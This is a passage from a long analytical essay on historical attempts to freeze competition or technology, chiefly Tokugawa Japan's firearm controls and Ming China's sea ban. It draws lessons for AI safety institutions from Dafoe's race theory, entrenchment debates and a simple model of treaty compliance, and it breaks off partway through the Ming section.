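# Historical attempts to freeze competition or technology, and what they suggest for AI safety institutions

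## What it means to freeze a competition, and why AI strategists study past attempts

A freeze is an organised attempt to stop or cap a competition, or to halt the spread of a technique, and its makers intend it to last. Governments have frozen battleship building and territorial claims, and craftsmen have frozen the number of workshops in a town. If people drop a technique because something better came along, that is not a freeze, since nobody set out to stop it. A truce that both sides expect to break within months is not a freeze either.

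Who imposes a restriction determines who can enforce it and who can leave it. A ruler may restrict subjects, as the Tokugawa shoguns did with guns in Japan and the Ming emperors did with private sea trade in China. The ruler has officials and courts, and the subjects cannot opt out, but the ruler's authority stops at the border. An association may restrict its members, as European craft guilds did. It can fine or expel them, often with a town government's backing, but it has much less power over people who never joined. Rival states may also restrict one another by treaty, as they did in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty. No higher authority governs the parties to a treaty. A state can usually leave, and the penalty for breaking the treaty is whatever the other states choose to impose.

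AI strategists study past attempts to freeze competition because they worry about races. If companies or states compete hard to build more powerful AI, each has a reason to skimp on safety. The obvious remedy is an institution that limits the competition, such as a regulator, a treaty or a set of commitments among developers. The limit would have to last as long as the danger does, possibly for a very long time, and history provides some evidence about whether such limits tend to last.

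### Dafoe's account of competition

Much of the theory behind the worry comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Historians of technology had a saying that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything; it merely opens a door. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door but added that military and economic competition "forces us through" it.

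When a new technique appears, most groups can ignore it until one adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose land, money or people to that group. Eventually everyone uses it, including those who would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe describes this as layers of selection, with economic and military competition above personal and cultural choices. A society can make those choices freely until the competition above limits them. This seldom happens, because wars are rare, so a historian studying one workshop over a decade sees people making choices. The pattern that nobody chose becomes visible over a much longer period, such as five centuries.

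His smaller example, borrowed from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Local power plants under local control arguably suited British political habits, and they survived until war made the extra cost unbearable and the country moved towards a national grid. He sees Tokugawa Japan's control of firearms as a similar choice, which lasted while Western powers left Japan alone. He also grants that military competition has weakened in the modern era, so the pressure may be milder now than for most of history.

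Many scholars dislike this line of thought. According to Dotson (2015), scholars in his field widely recognise that technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society must adapt, has an antidemocratic slant. He examines how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. Another objection is that this belief is self-fulfilling, because officials who think nothing can stop a technology will not try to stop it. Dafoe answers that reformers will waste their effort unless they understand accurately where they will meet resistance from the system. Past freezes are evidence in this dispute, since one that held for generations despite a strong incentive to break it would count against the stronger versions of Dafoe's view.

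Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from the familiar fear that AI developers in a race will cut corners on safety. He argues that the same pressure applies to any value that makes its holder less competitive, and his examples include privacy and relative equality. He uses "value erosion" to mean the loss of things people care about because competitors who sacrifice them win.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mattias Polborn of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and whatever they spend on speed they cannot spend on safety. Safety standards can also erode through imitation, because some companies judge their own safeguards against what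 their competitors do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives two ways this could happen. A single company that breaks ranks might lead many others to follow at once, or all the companies might lower their standards gradually without noticing.

Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, roughly estimates how much danger a racer would accept, using the game theory of wars of attrition, in which two players bid up the risk until one gives way. If both players are rational and understand the game, each can expect to spend about a third of what the prize is worth. A leader who would gain as much from victory as they would lose from nuclear war should then be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe suspects that real contests could go worse, since leaders may be overconfident, may care about winning for its own sake, and may each think their own conduct is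 safer than the other side's.

One objection is that two centuries of fierce competition have left most people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that this may have been luck, because competition happened to reward treating people well. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and states grew strong by having educated and cooperative citizens. AI that replaces labour could end that. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that whether competition helps or harms people depends on circumstances. Competition sometimes rewards safety, as when parents pay more for a safer car seat. The worry about AI is strongest where the harm falls on people other than the buyer, or where being first is worth so much that nobody waits for the safer product.

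### The argument for entrenchment and the objection to it

If Dafoe is broadly right, a company or country that adopts a burdensome safety rule on its own will lose ground to competitors that do not, and will eventually either drop the rule or be driven out. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) sets out what it would take to escape this pressure. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and the farmers won the fights over land.

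Assadi finds three things that could in principle stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

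Someone who put each of these at one half would get a probability of at least one in eight. Assadi argues that a person needs quite specific and confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, though he does not defend any particular figure.

Some writers conclude from this that safety institutions must be protected from the competition they are meant to restrain. This is usually called entrenchment, which means making an institution hard to change or abolish, through high thresholds for amendment, a treaty with no easy exit, or control over something every rival needs. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued in this direction. According to the economist Robin Hanson's critical reading in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill wants civilisation to build enough central power to halt change for a while and to limit competition between values. The most extreme version is what Bostrom (2005),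 in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

People entrench an institution on purpose, whereas lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to persist for a very long time, whether or not anyone intended it. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in could come about, puts the timescale at centuries, millennia or longer. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events fairly likely to occur within the lifetimes of people now alive could have effects that last this long, among them the creation of AGI-enforced institutions. He says in his summary of the argument, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that he is not very confident they will happen. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and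 Carl Shulman have made a more technical case that AI could hold an institution steady for extremely long periods. If they are right, the first durable AI institutions could matter enormously, and a badly designed one could do enormous harm.

One objection to a freeze is that it preserves whatever was in place when it began, including mistakes. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that "safety is error correction" and points to medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find faults. He is arguing against a future in which a handful of private companies control frontier AI, but the argument also applies to a safety regime that those companies help to write. Such a regime would fix in place their current understanding of the risks, which is probably wrong in some important way because the field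 is young.

A freeze would also preserve the lead of incumbents, the parties already ahead when it begins. Incumbents have the most to gain from stopping a race they are winning, and they tend to take part in drafting the rules. A freeze can still be a good idea, since a restriction can benefit both the people who wrote it and everyone else. But incumbents may keep an institution going because it serves them, so its long life is not evidence that it did any good.

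Assadi shares much of the concern about competition but is wary of using a world government to stop it. Such a government could become a global tyranny, and he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a totalitarian state with no outside rivals could stagnate without ever falling behind. He also cites Hanson's suggestion that organisations without competitors rot. Dafoe, too, acknowledges the danger of excessive centralisation. Perhaps Assadi's most awkward point is that if competition really does leave decision-makers as little room to act as the theory of value erosion suggests, those who set out to stop it should expect to fail.

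The disagreement seems to be about which error would be worse, a safety rule too weak to survive competition or a bad rule too strong to repeal. As a compromise, a founder could entrench a few narrow limits and a procedure for revising everything else. Whether anyone has managed this is one of the more useful things to look for in the historical record.

### When does a party keep to a freeze?

According to Dafoe, restraint among rivals requires agreement about which actions are unacceptable, a way to observe compliance (called verification), and an incentive to comply, usually a sanction. A simple model shows how the last two depend on each other.

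Two rivals have agreed to hold back. Each year that both do so is worth R to each of them. Either can defect, which means breaking the restriction, openly or in secret, while the other keeps it. Defection is worth T a year to the defector until those who could respond discover it, which takes L years (the detection lag). The agreement then ends for good, leaving both sides in open rivalry, which is worth P a year to each. We assume T > R > P. The parties are also somewhat impatient, so a payoff one year from now counts for only d times the same payoff today, where d is between 0 and 1.

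A party that keeps to the freeze for ever collects R/(1 − d) in present value. A party that defects today collects T for L years and P from then on, which comes to

[T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L] / (1 − d).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and a little rearranging turns that into

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is how much a punishment that arrives after L years counts today. The right side is the yearly gain from cheating divided by the yearly loss when successful cheating gives way to open rivalry. Slow detection shrinks the left side, and a bigger prize pushes the right side up towards 1.

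Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. The right side is 2/4, or 0.5, and 0.9^L stays above 0.5 until L reaches about 6.6 years, so these parties can tolerate quite poor verification. If the prize rises to T = 9 with the other values unchanged, the right side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the longest tolerable lag falls to about 2.7 years. At T = 41 it is roughly six months. Making open rivalry more unpleasant lengthens the tolerable lag. With T back at 5 and P cut to 0, it is about 8.7 years.

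The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured R or T for any real treaty, but in real treaties too, a larger prize shortens the tolerable lag. This suggests why a limit on battleships, which take years to build in large and visible yards, might be easier to keep than a limit on something that fits inside a laboratory. Dafoe also expects that each further advance in AI may keep bringing rewards for longer than advances in nuclear weapons did, which would keep T high.

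The model depends heavily on the assumption that discovering a defection leads to lasting open rivalry. If the other parties forgive the cheat, or disagree about how to respond, the punishment is lighter and the tolerable lag is shorter. If the cheat has used its head start to build a lead that nobody can close, it may do better after discovery than P suggests, and the threat then deters very little. The model also assumes that evidence of cheating is clear. Dafoe's chapter points out that noisy signals make mutual restraint harder to build, and that inspection carries its own risk, because a state that opens its arsenal to reassure a rival also reveals its weaknesses to that rival.

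The model has two further gaps when applied to history. Its condition best fits a treaty among equals. A subject who smuggles against a ruler's ban faces prison or worse, while a guild member who breaks the rules faces expulsion, so P means something different for each of them. The model also omits substitution, in which rivalry shifts from what the rules restrict to what they leave alone. Two states can honour every clause of an agreement and still compete as fiercely as ever in an area the drafters overlooked.

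### Four questions for seven cases

We can compare such different episodes by asking how long each freeze lasted, whom it served, what eroded it, and what it suggests for AI safety institutions whose founders want them to last.

How long a freeze lasted is harder to measure than it looks, because a freeze has both a legal life and an effective life. The legal life is the years the restriction is formally in force, and the effective life is the years it changes what people or states do. A speed limit that police never check has a long legal life and almost no effective one. The effective life can also be the longer of the two, if people keep following a rule out of habit after it lapses. Dates of enactment and repeal are usually easy to find, but estimating effective life requires guessing what people would have done without the rule. For example, if a country signs a treaty against a weapon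 it never wanted, that isn't a case of successful restraint.

Asking whom a freeze served means identifying both the incumbents who benefited and those who lost out, such as the journeyman who could not open a shop or the state that had to accept a smaller fleet. The causes of erosion include defection, substitution, pressure from outsiders whom the rule never bound, and loss of interest among its enforcers. The last question, what a case suggests for AI, calls for the most caution because guns or fishing boats may resemble AI systems only superficially.

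The seven cases cover all three arrangements, with two rulers, one family of associations and four treaty regimes. Some restrict a technique and others cap a contest. Four have ended, so historians know how they turned out. The other three, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty, are still in force and differ greatly in how far the parties can inspect one another. Tokugawa Japan deserves extra attention because Dafoe bases much of his theory on it.

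The famous historical freezes are a biased sample. They probably make freezing look easier than it is, because agreements that fell apart within months left few records and attracted few historians.

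## Tokugawa Japan's control of firearms

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867, controlled who could make guns, and together with the local lords beneath them they controlled what ordinary people could do with guns. The shoguns mainly froze war among the lords and the improvement of weapons, while guns stayed in ordinary use in the villages. Since 1979 many English-language writers have said that Japan gave up firearms altogether, which would make it the clearest known case of a society abandoning a useful weapon, but historians of Japan reject that account.

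### From the first matchlocks to the sword hunt

In 1543 Portuguese traders landed on Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu, carrying matchlocks (muskets in which a smouldering cord lights the powder). The island's lord bought some and had smiths copy them, and within two years craftsmen in three places on Japan's main island were making their own. Cruder handguns had come from China earlier, and some scholars think pirates had already brought matchlocks from Southeast Asia.

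Japan had no effective central government at the time. Morillo (1995) argues in *Guns and Government* that the regional lords' warring domains were in practice independent states that shared a culture and a powerless emperor. The domains fought one another for survival, and guns spread fast, much as Dafoe's account of competition would predict. The Date family sent 100 gunners to the invasion of Korea in 1592 and fielded 1,200 at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600.

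Morillo doubts, however, that guns drove the wider change in Japanese warfare. Large infantry formations need drill, which requires a ruler who can gather thousands of men and feed them while they train. If guns had caused the change, it should have come decades after 1543. He finds that stronger government came first and that guns were added to armies that were already growing. This matters for the later control of firearms because a government that can drill thousands of gunners has most of what it needs to keep track of guns.

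The warlord Oda Nobunaga began uniting Japan, and his successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, largely finished. A third warlord, Tokugawa Ieyasu, won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and destroyed his last rivals at Osaka in 1615.

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018), a review of what Japanese historians have established, says the main purpose of Hideyoshi's Sword Hunting Ordinance of 1588 was to separate warriors, who wore two swords in public, from everyone else. Writers who believe that Japan disarmed its people usually start with this ordinance, whose first article ordered peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other military equipment. Enomoto points out that the second article mentions only long and short swords, and the surviving lists of what officials collected fit her reading. In Kaga province they took 2,613 long and short swords, 160 spears and no guns. A list from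 Senboku in 1590 has 2,980 swords and 26 guns. Hideyoshi did ban shooting in three areas near his castle, but people there could still own guns.

### How the shogunate controlled guns

Ieyasu's government began by controlling the gunmakers. In 1607 it made Nagahama, the district that contains the gunsmiths' village of Kunitomo, the only authorised place to produce guns and gunpowder. It told the smiths not to travel to other provinces, not to share their methods and not to sell a gun without first reporting to Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo). Some smiths turned to making swords or left for other towns, so the shogunate appointed a commissioner of guns to keep the rest in place and paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything. Around 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones lived there under this arrangement. By 1632 the shogunate had appointed similar officials for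 powder and ammunition.

The monopoly was incomplete. The port of Sakai kept making guns in large numbers, though its smiths also needed approval for their sales. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade. He then set up a hidden gun works in his own territory, which was still producing in the nineteenth century.

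The lords were the people most able to start a war. From 1635 the shogunate made them spend alternate years in Edo and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. Lauro's *Displaying Authority* (2012) calls this system of alternate attendance by far the most influential and long-lived of the shogunate's measures against the lords. A lord had to travel with a retinue that suited his rank and maintain a grand house in Edo, which used up money that might have paid for an army. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads watched especially for guns entering Edo and hostage women leaving it.

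A lord might also have bought weapons abroad, but the shogunate restricted the building of ocean-going ships and narrowed foreign trade over several decades. It expelled the Spanish in 1624 and the Portuguese in 1639, and after 1641 it confined the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Some Asian trade continued, but officials watched it closely.

Control in the villages worked differently, because farmers needed guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. A villager needed an accepted purpose to have one. Officials distinguished guns for scaring animals, which farmers were supposed to fire without live ammunition, from hunters' guns and the rare gun for self-defence. Hunters usually owned their weapons, but a farmer's gun nominally belonged to the lord, whose officials registered it and lent it out for a season or a year. The licence was a wooden tag.

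Villages handled day-to-day supervision. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year and was refused because his neighbours thought him selfish. They gave the gun to somebody they trusted. Villagers sealed unused guns, and they had to tell the domain when a gun needed repair or replacement so that officials could update the register.

The shogunate reserved its harshest threats for the use of weapons. In 1610 it forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but avoided fighting their neighbours because they feared this punishment.

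The rules grew stricter over the century. In 1657 the shogunate limited guns in the Kantō, the region around Edo, to hunting in the mountains and farm work. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates in the region to license hunters and confiscate other guns, and it had to repeat the instruction in 1675. The fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, extended these controls to the whole country in the 1680s as part of a campaign against killing animals. In some places officials confiscated many guns. A survey in the domain of Kishū counted 6,994 guns for hunting and frightening animals, and 8,013 confiscated guns.

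Enforcement depended on a tacit bargain in which the lords appeared to obey but applied the edicts as it suited them, and the shogunate overlooked a good deal as long as no disorder broke out. J.F. van Overmeer Fischer, a Dutch resident of Dejima in the 1820s, observed that the laws were too severe to apply to the letter.

The one major breakdown of order came early, in 1637, when some 14,000 peasants, by one estimate, rose against their lords in Shimabara and Amakusa in western Japan. Many of them hunted regularly and shot well, which may be one reason an army of about 120,000 with cannon struggled to defeat them. The army won in 1638 and killed most of the rebels and their families, perhaps 37,000 people. Japan then had no serious civil conflict for more than two centuries.

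### Perry and the scramble to rearm

US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with orders to open Japan to trade. As Dafoe tells it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Perry's steamships astonished the Japanese because they moved upwind without sails. Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships to finish the negotiations.

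Some Japanese had foreseen the danger. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai called for the adoption of foreign weapons as the only way to resist foreign influence, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan wrote a damning report on Edo's coastal defences. But the shogunate was short of money, and it could not easily let the lords rearm because they might use their new weapons against it.

After Perry's visit the shogunate had little choice but to rearm. In 1855 officials planned to make 10,000 small arms at a new armoury in Edo, and in 1861 contracted gunnery teachers produced 8,000 Dutch-pattern muskets. By then better rifles were arriving from the United States, and the shogunate was drawing up another plan, for 2,000 rifles and 25 rifled field guns. The domains also rearmed, and forces from two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the war that brought down the shogunate in 1868, fifteen years after Perry's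 first visit. The new government quickly modernised the country in the emperor's name.

### Perrin's thesis and Dafoe's use of the case

The popular version of these events comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese, whose army had once reached the Chinese border using guns, stopped using them after 1637 and stayed almost entirely free of them for over 200 years. He attributed much of this to the feelings of the samurai, who prized the sword and disliked a weapon with which a peasant could kill his superior from a distance.

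Perrin's book appeared during the Cold War, and readers saw the parallel with nuclear weapons. Kirkus Reviews described the episode as history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock. The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's larger claim that a no-growth economy was compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. Both sides of the American gun debate have since used Perrin's account. Supporters of gun control cite Japan as a success, and opponents reply that only a dictatorship could have done it.

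Dafoe tells a similar story, but he was looking for a society that chose a path against the pressure of military and economic competition, so that he could see what happened to it. In his account, the shogunate gathered everyone who knew how to make guns and paid them not to make any, and Japan lost the technology. The choice held until Perry forced the country open. Dafoe values the case because force is so visibly the cause of the change. In most other cases, weaker societies also imitate stronger ones out of admiration, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from force.

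Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, suggested that only an island could have done this. On the steppes of Asia, fear of invasion would have kept rulers attentive to their defences, whereas Japan, protected by the sea, could fall a long way behind before it mattered. Dafoe agreed. If they are right, Japan's geography delayed the pressure of competition for an unusually long time but did not remove it.

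### What the historians found

Enomoto bases much of her correction of Perrin on the work of two Japanese historians, Hisashi Fujiki and Kōichi Takei. The strongest evidence against Perrin comes from the domains' own registers. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors held 200. In some major parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by peasants rose by a third, from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. That period includes the rising of 1637-38, when Japan is supposed to have given up the gun. In mountain villages at Shiiba, where people hunted, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

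The aftermath of the rising is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. The lord of Karatsu, whose domain included Amakusa, confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords from the surviving rebels. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt and appointed Yamazaki Ieharu in his place. Yamazaki returned the guns as soon as he took office in 1639. A government bent on abolishing firearms is unlikely to have tolerated that. Yamazaki and his superiors evidently thought that local peasants needed guns for ordinary purposes.

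Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, explains why there was so little shooting in a country with so many guns. For most of the period, villagers thought of guns as farm tools. Peasants sometimes took guns to protests against their lords, but they fired them as signals. Lords generally did not shoot at protesters, partly because the shogunate restricted it and partly because they would lose standing with the people they governed. Howell finds that from the 1840s, fear of masterless samurai and other armed wanderers led villagers to treat guns as weapons again.

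If anything, the registers undercount the guns. Howell's study reports that officials in the village of Sanbagawa counted 94 guns a week before an inspection in 1839, then counted again and found six more. In that period, the shogunate's inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages in the Kantō. They generally registered these guns without punishing anyone, presumably because people would not have produced them otherwise.

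The warriors had not rejected guns either. Lauro describes how they made marksmanship one of the traditional martial arts and carried decorated matchlocks in processions, weddings and funerals. Eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls of instruction between 1608 and 1621 alone. Tokugawa Ieyasu had a reputation as a fine shot, which suggests that he did not despise firearms.

Perrin cites John Rodgers, an American naval officer who landed on Tanegashima in 1855 and reported that the people there hardly seemed to know how to use guns. His report may be accurate for the people he met on that island, but it can't outweigh the registers, which officials compiled for their own use over two centuries. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, retells Perrin's account with some sympathy but includes another fact that fits it poorly. After 1868 the new government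 found thousands of old matchlocks in its storehouses, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai.

### Peace or prohibition?

The Tokugawa period still brought a long halt in military technology. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, the matchlock remained the dominant firearm in Japan for more than three centuries, while newer designs gradually replaced it in the West. The shogunate knew of flintlocks, which strike a spark and need no burning cord, from 1643 at the latest, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they never became more than gifts and objects of study. Craftsmen kept making improvements, but none that would have changed how wars were fought. Barrels made in the village of Kunitomo became narrower and lighter, and a smith from there designed an air gun around 1820.

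Historians disagree about what caused the halt. Peter Lorge argues that Japan's gunpowder revolution was "not so much halted or reversed as rendered irrelevant by peace," and Conrad Totman, in a review of Perrin, wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended." Alexander Astroth, who takes the minority view, accepts that the country was at peace but argues that gunmaking and innovation stopped in the seventeenth century because the shogunate deliberately stopped them. In his account, the lords could not get guns at home or abroad, and once they could not arm themselves, the shogunate no longer needed many new guns of its own. lupusyonderboy quotes all three and sides partly with Astroth.

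Astroth's case is stronger than the majority view allows. The shogunate paid gunsmiths to sit idle, which would have been a waste of money if peace alone had ended the trade. Gun prices also rose as guns became scarce, which suggests that somebody was restricting supply, since a simple loss of interest should have lowered prices. Sakai's gunsmiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, long after the last great battle, because villagers wanted licensed guns for their fields. The steepest falls came after new rules, first the edicts of 1657 and then Tsunayoshi's nationwide controls, while the country remained at peace.

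The same figures also weaken his argument. Production at Sakai peaked half a century after the order of 1607, so the shogunate did not end gunmaking by decree. Some of the later decline came from customers switching to local gunsmiths in the domains from those in Sakai and Kunitomo, who had to wait for official permission. The figures themselves are also uncertain. lupusyonderboy gives 53 large and 334 small matchlocks as the shogunate's standing orders in alternate years, while other accounts give the same two figures as Nagahama's entire output from 1625 to 1673.

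Peace seems to explain better than the controls why the shoguns did not adopt newer guns. The rules did not prevent a shogun from ordering flintlocks for his own arsenal, but he had no enemy to use them on. The controls probably mattered more for the lords, who had more reason to want better guns because each had rivals and some had fought Ieyasu within living memory. Peace and the controls also reinforced each other. The controls made it hard for any lord to build up a decisive advantage, and few lords had much reason to test them as long as nobody expected a war.

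The lord of Sendai defected, and his successors kept the gun works going into the nineteenth century, so the detection lag was about as long as it could be. Under the simple model in the previous section, verification that poor should have led to widespread cheating and a new arms race, but no arms race followed. The most likely explanation is that weak verification was enough because a lord could gain little by cheating. Even with a secret store of muskets, he could not defeat the shogun and all the other lords together.

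How long the freeze lasted depends on which part of it one means. The lords kept the peace for about 250 years, from 1615 until the 1860s. The halt in weapon design lasted about as long and ended within a few years of Perry's arrival. Gun ownership was never frozen, although that is what the case is famous for.

### Whom it served

The Tokugawa family benefited most. It had already won power, and the controls made it very hard for anyone to challenge its rule. The lords gave up their independence but kept their domains, and they also benefited because confiscating unlicensed guns made their subjects rely on them for weapons and protection. Ordinary samurai kept their rank and stipends for generations after the fighting ended.

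The results were more mixed for peasants. Before unification they had to defend themselves against bandits and aggressive neighbours, and Enomoto reports that they felt less need to carry weapons once the domains took over their defence. But they also lived under a threat of collective execution and had little say in how their lords ruled them. The gunsmiths' losses were clearer. Those at Kunitomo could not accept private commissions until 1731, and those at Sakai could not until 1746. Many families went into debt or out of business in the meantime.

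After more than a century of war, most people in Japan benefited from the long peace, but the system lasted because it suited those who ran it.

### What the case suggests for AI

Perrin's version would have been a more encouraging precedent, because if a whole society had given up a weapon that it knew how to make and had good reason to want, perhaps people could do the same with some kinds of AI. The historians' version offers much less support for that hope, and anyone who cites Japan as proof that a country can "uninvent" a technology is relying on a mistaken account of what happened.

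Dafoe's argument mostly holds, although he is wrong that Japan lost the technology of firearms. His larger point only requires that Japan fell behind while it faced no serious military rival and changed course when one appeared, and that did happen. But gun control may have had little to do with Japan falling behind. Perry's advantage was in steam engines and heavy cannon, which came from an industrial revolution that Japan had not had. Britain had beaten Qing China a decade earlier, even though the Chinese armies had never stopped using guns. Japan might have been nearly as vulnerable in 1853 without any restrictions on gunsmiths.

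The encouraging lesson for AI safety institutions is that a government with a monopoly of force can maintain a freeze at home for a very long time, even with poor information. The shogunate registered guns, tied each one to a permitted use, left the vetting to neighbours who knew the applicant, and punished violence severely, so it did not need to eliminate guns. A national regulator could similarly license powerful AI systems for particular uses and heavily penalise others. It could also watch the few companies that make the most advanced chips, as the shogunate watched Kunitomo, though Sendai shows that a determined party can get round such a monopoly by sending people to learn the trade.

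These controls gave the shogunate no power over foreigners. It had decades of warning from the Dutch and its own scholars, but the freeze had become part of how the Tokugawa stayed in power, and they could not relax it without arming the lords who eventually overthrew them. If a country paused AI development alone while developers abroad carried on, its pause would similarly last only as long as those developers were too far behind, or too uninterested, to exploit it. The country would need either to bring the foreign developers into the pause or to keep the ability to catch up quickly, and it would have to decide in advance who could lift the restrictions and when.

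The Tokugawa controlled weapons only after defeating their rivals, when there was little left to gain by cheating. An AI regulator would have to begin while rivals were still competing and still had much to gain.

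## Ming China's ban on private sea trade

In 1371 the first emperor of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) banned private sea trade. Historians call the policy the *haijin*, or sea ban, and it remained law until 1567. Unlike the Tokugawa controls on firearms, it restricted something that many people needed for their living and that became more profitable over time. Coastal officials let much of the trade continue. When the court began to enforce the ban strictly, around 1550, many of the merchants turned to piracy.

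### What the ban covered

The Hongwu emperor, who reigned from 1368 to 1398, forbade Chinese people to go abroad without permission, build ocean-going ships, trade with foreigners or help smugglers. The penalty could be death for the offender and banishment for the family.

Foreign trade remained legal only as part of tribute missions, in which foreign rulers sent envoys with local products to acknowledge the emperor's superiority. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, describes three kinds of trade under this system. The envoys exchanged their tribute for gifts from the emperor. Ming officials bought other goods that arrived with the mission, at prices they set. Foreign merchants travelling with the envoys could also sell to Chinese merchants through government-appointed brokers, who collected duties. Missions from Southeast Asia had to use the port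 of Guangzhou, those from the Ryukyu Islands Quanzhou, and those from Japan and Korea Ningbo. Chinese merchants could therefore legally buy foreign goods when a mission arrived, but could not legally sail abroad to get them.

The emperor did create one outlet for trade. In 1372 he made the Ryukyu kingdom, a chain of islands between Taiwan and Kyushu, a tributary of China. Pirates from Kyushu used its harbour at Naha, and he reckoned they would gain more by delivering Japanese sulphur and horses there in exchange for Chinese goods than by raiding his coast. The Ming government supplied the kingdom with money and, for fifty years, with ships. Ryukyuan missions carried Chinese silk and ceramics to Southeast Asia and brought back pepper, ivory and fragrant woods for the court. Zurndorfer finds that raids on China subsided. The early Ming state also had a powerful military, so the outlet may not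 have been the only cause.

### Why the court wanted it

The immediate reason for the ban was piracy. Raiders from the Japanese islands were stealing grain and kidnapping people to sell as slaves. Zurndorfer adds that the emperor feared the surviving supporters of Zhang Shicheng and Fang Guozhen, two coastal warlords who had opposed him. The emperor also disliked commerce, distrusted foreigners and wanted villages to be self-sufficient. A few years later he banned gold and silver as money in favour of paper, and he probably wanted the sea ban to keep precious metal in the country.

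In *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, Siu (2022) uses records of court discussions to argue that the Ming court banned private sea trade partly to maximise its own revenue, since it could earn more from a monopoly on trade than from taxing other people's trade. Most historians have assumed instead that the court sacrificed trade to some other goal. Siu gives piracy less weight than the court's worries about unpredictable states overseas. Other aims included bringing coastal people under the new dynasty's authority and keeping firearms technology from spreading abroad.

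Korea's Chosŏn dynasty introduced similar controls in the early fifteenth century, which suggests that the Ming ban had more to do with the problems new dynasties face than with one emperor's dislike of merchants. Court discussions may make a policy look more calculated than it was, but the revenue motive helps explain why the ban outlasted the pirates who prompted it.

### The end of Zheng He's voyages

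Popular histories often treat the ban and the end of the eunuch admiral Zheng He's voyages as one event. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), he led seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433, reaching the Persian Gulf and East Africa. A typical fleet had more than 300 vessels and 28,000 people. The state ran these expeditions, and private sea trade was illegal throughout. The ban helped the emperor's fleets by sparing them Chinese competitors.

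Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, a textbook extract, attributes the end of the expeditions to officials' complaints about high costs and modest returns. Siu describes a struggle for revenue between the emperors and their officials. The officials had to find money for the fleets, while eunuchs who answered to the emperor kept the proceeds. In 1421, after lightning burned down three new palace halls, the emperor took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They attacked the voyages, and he suspended them. He and a later emperor revived them, but in 1435 an eight-year-old came to the throne and the officials took charge. They cancelled further voyages, closed the offices that ran the ocean-going fleet, and demolished its ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

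This ended the state's role in long-distance trade but kept the ban on private trade. Merchants took over the trade, although the law treated them as criminals.

### Long years of lax enforcement

During the fifteenth century, Chinese merchants sailed regularly from Guangzhou towards the Malay peninsula and Java, and from Quanzhou towards the Philippines and Borneo. Some disguised their cargoes as part of tribute missions. Others stayed abroad indefinitely because the ban made it dangerous to come home. The historian Wang Gungwu traces permanent Chinese communities overseas partly to the ban.

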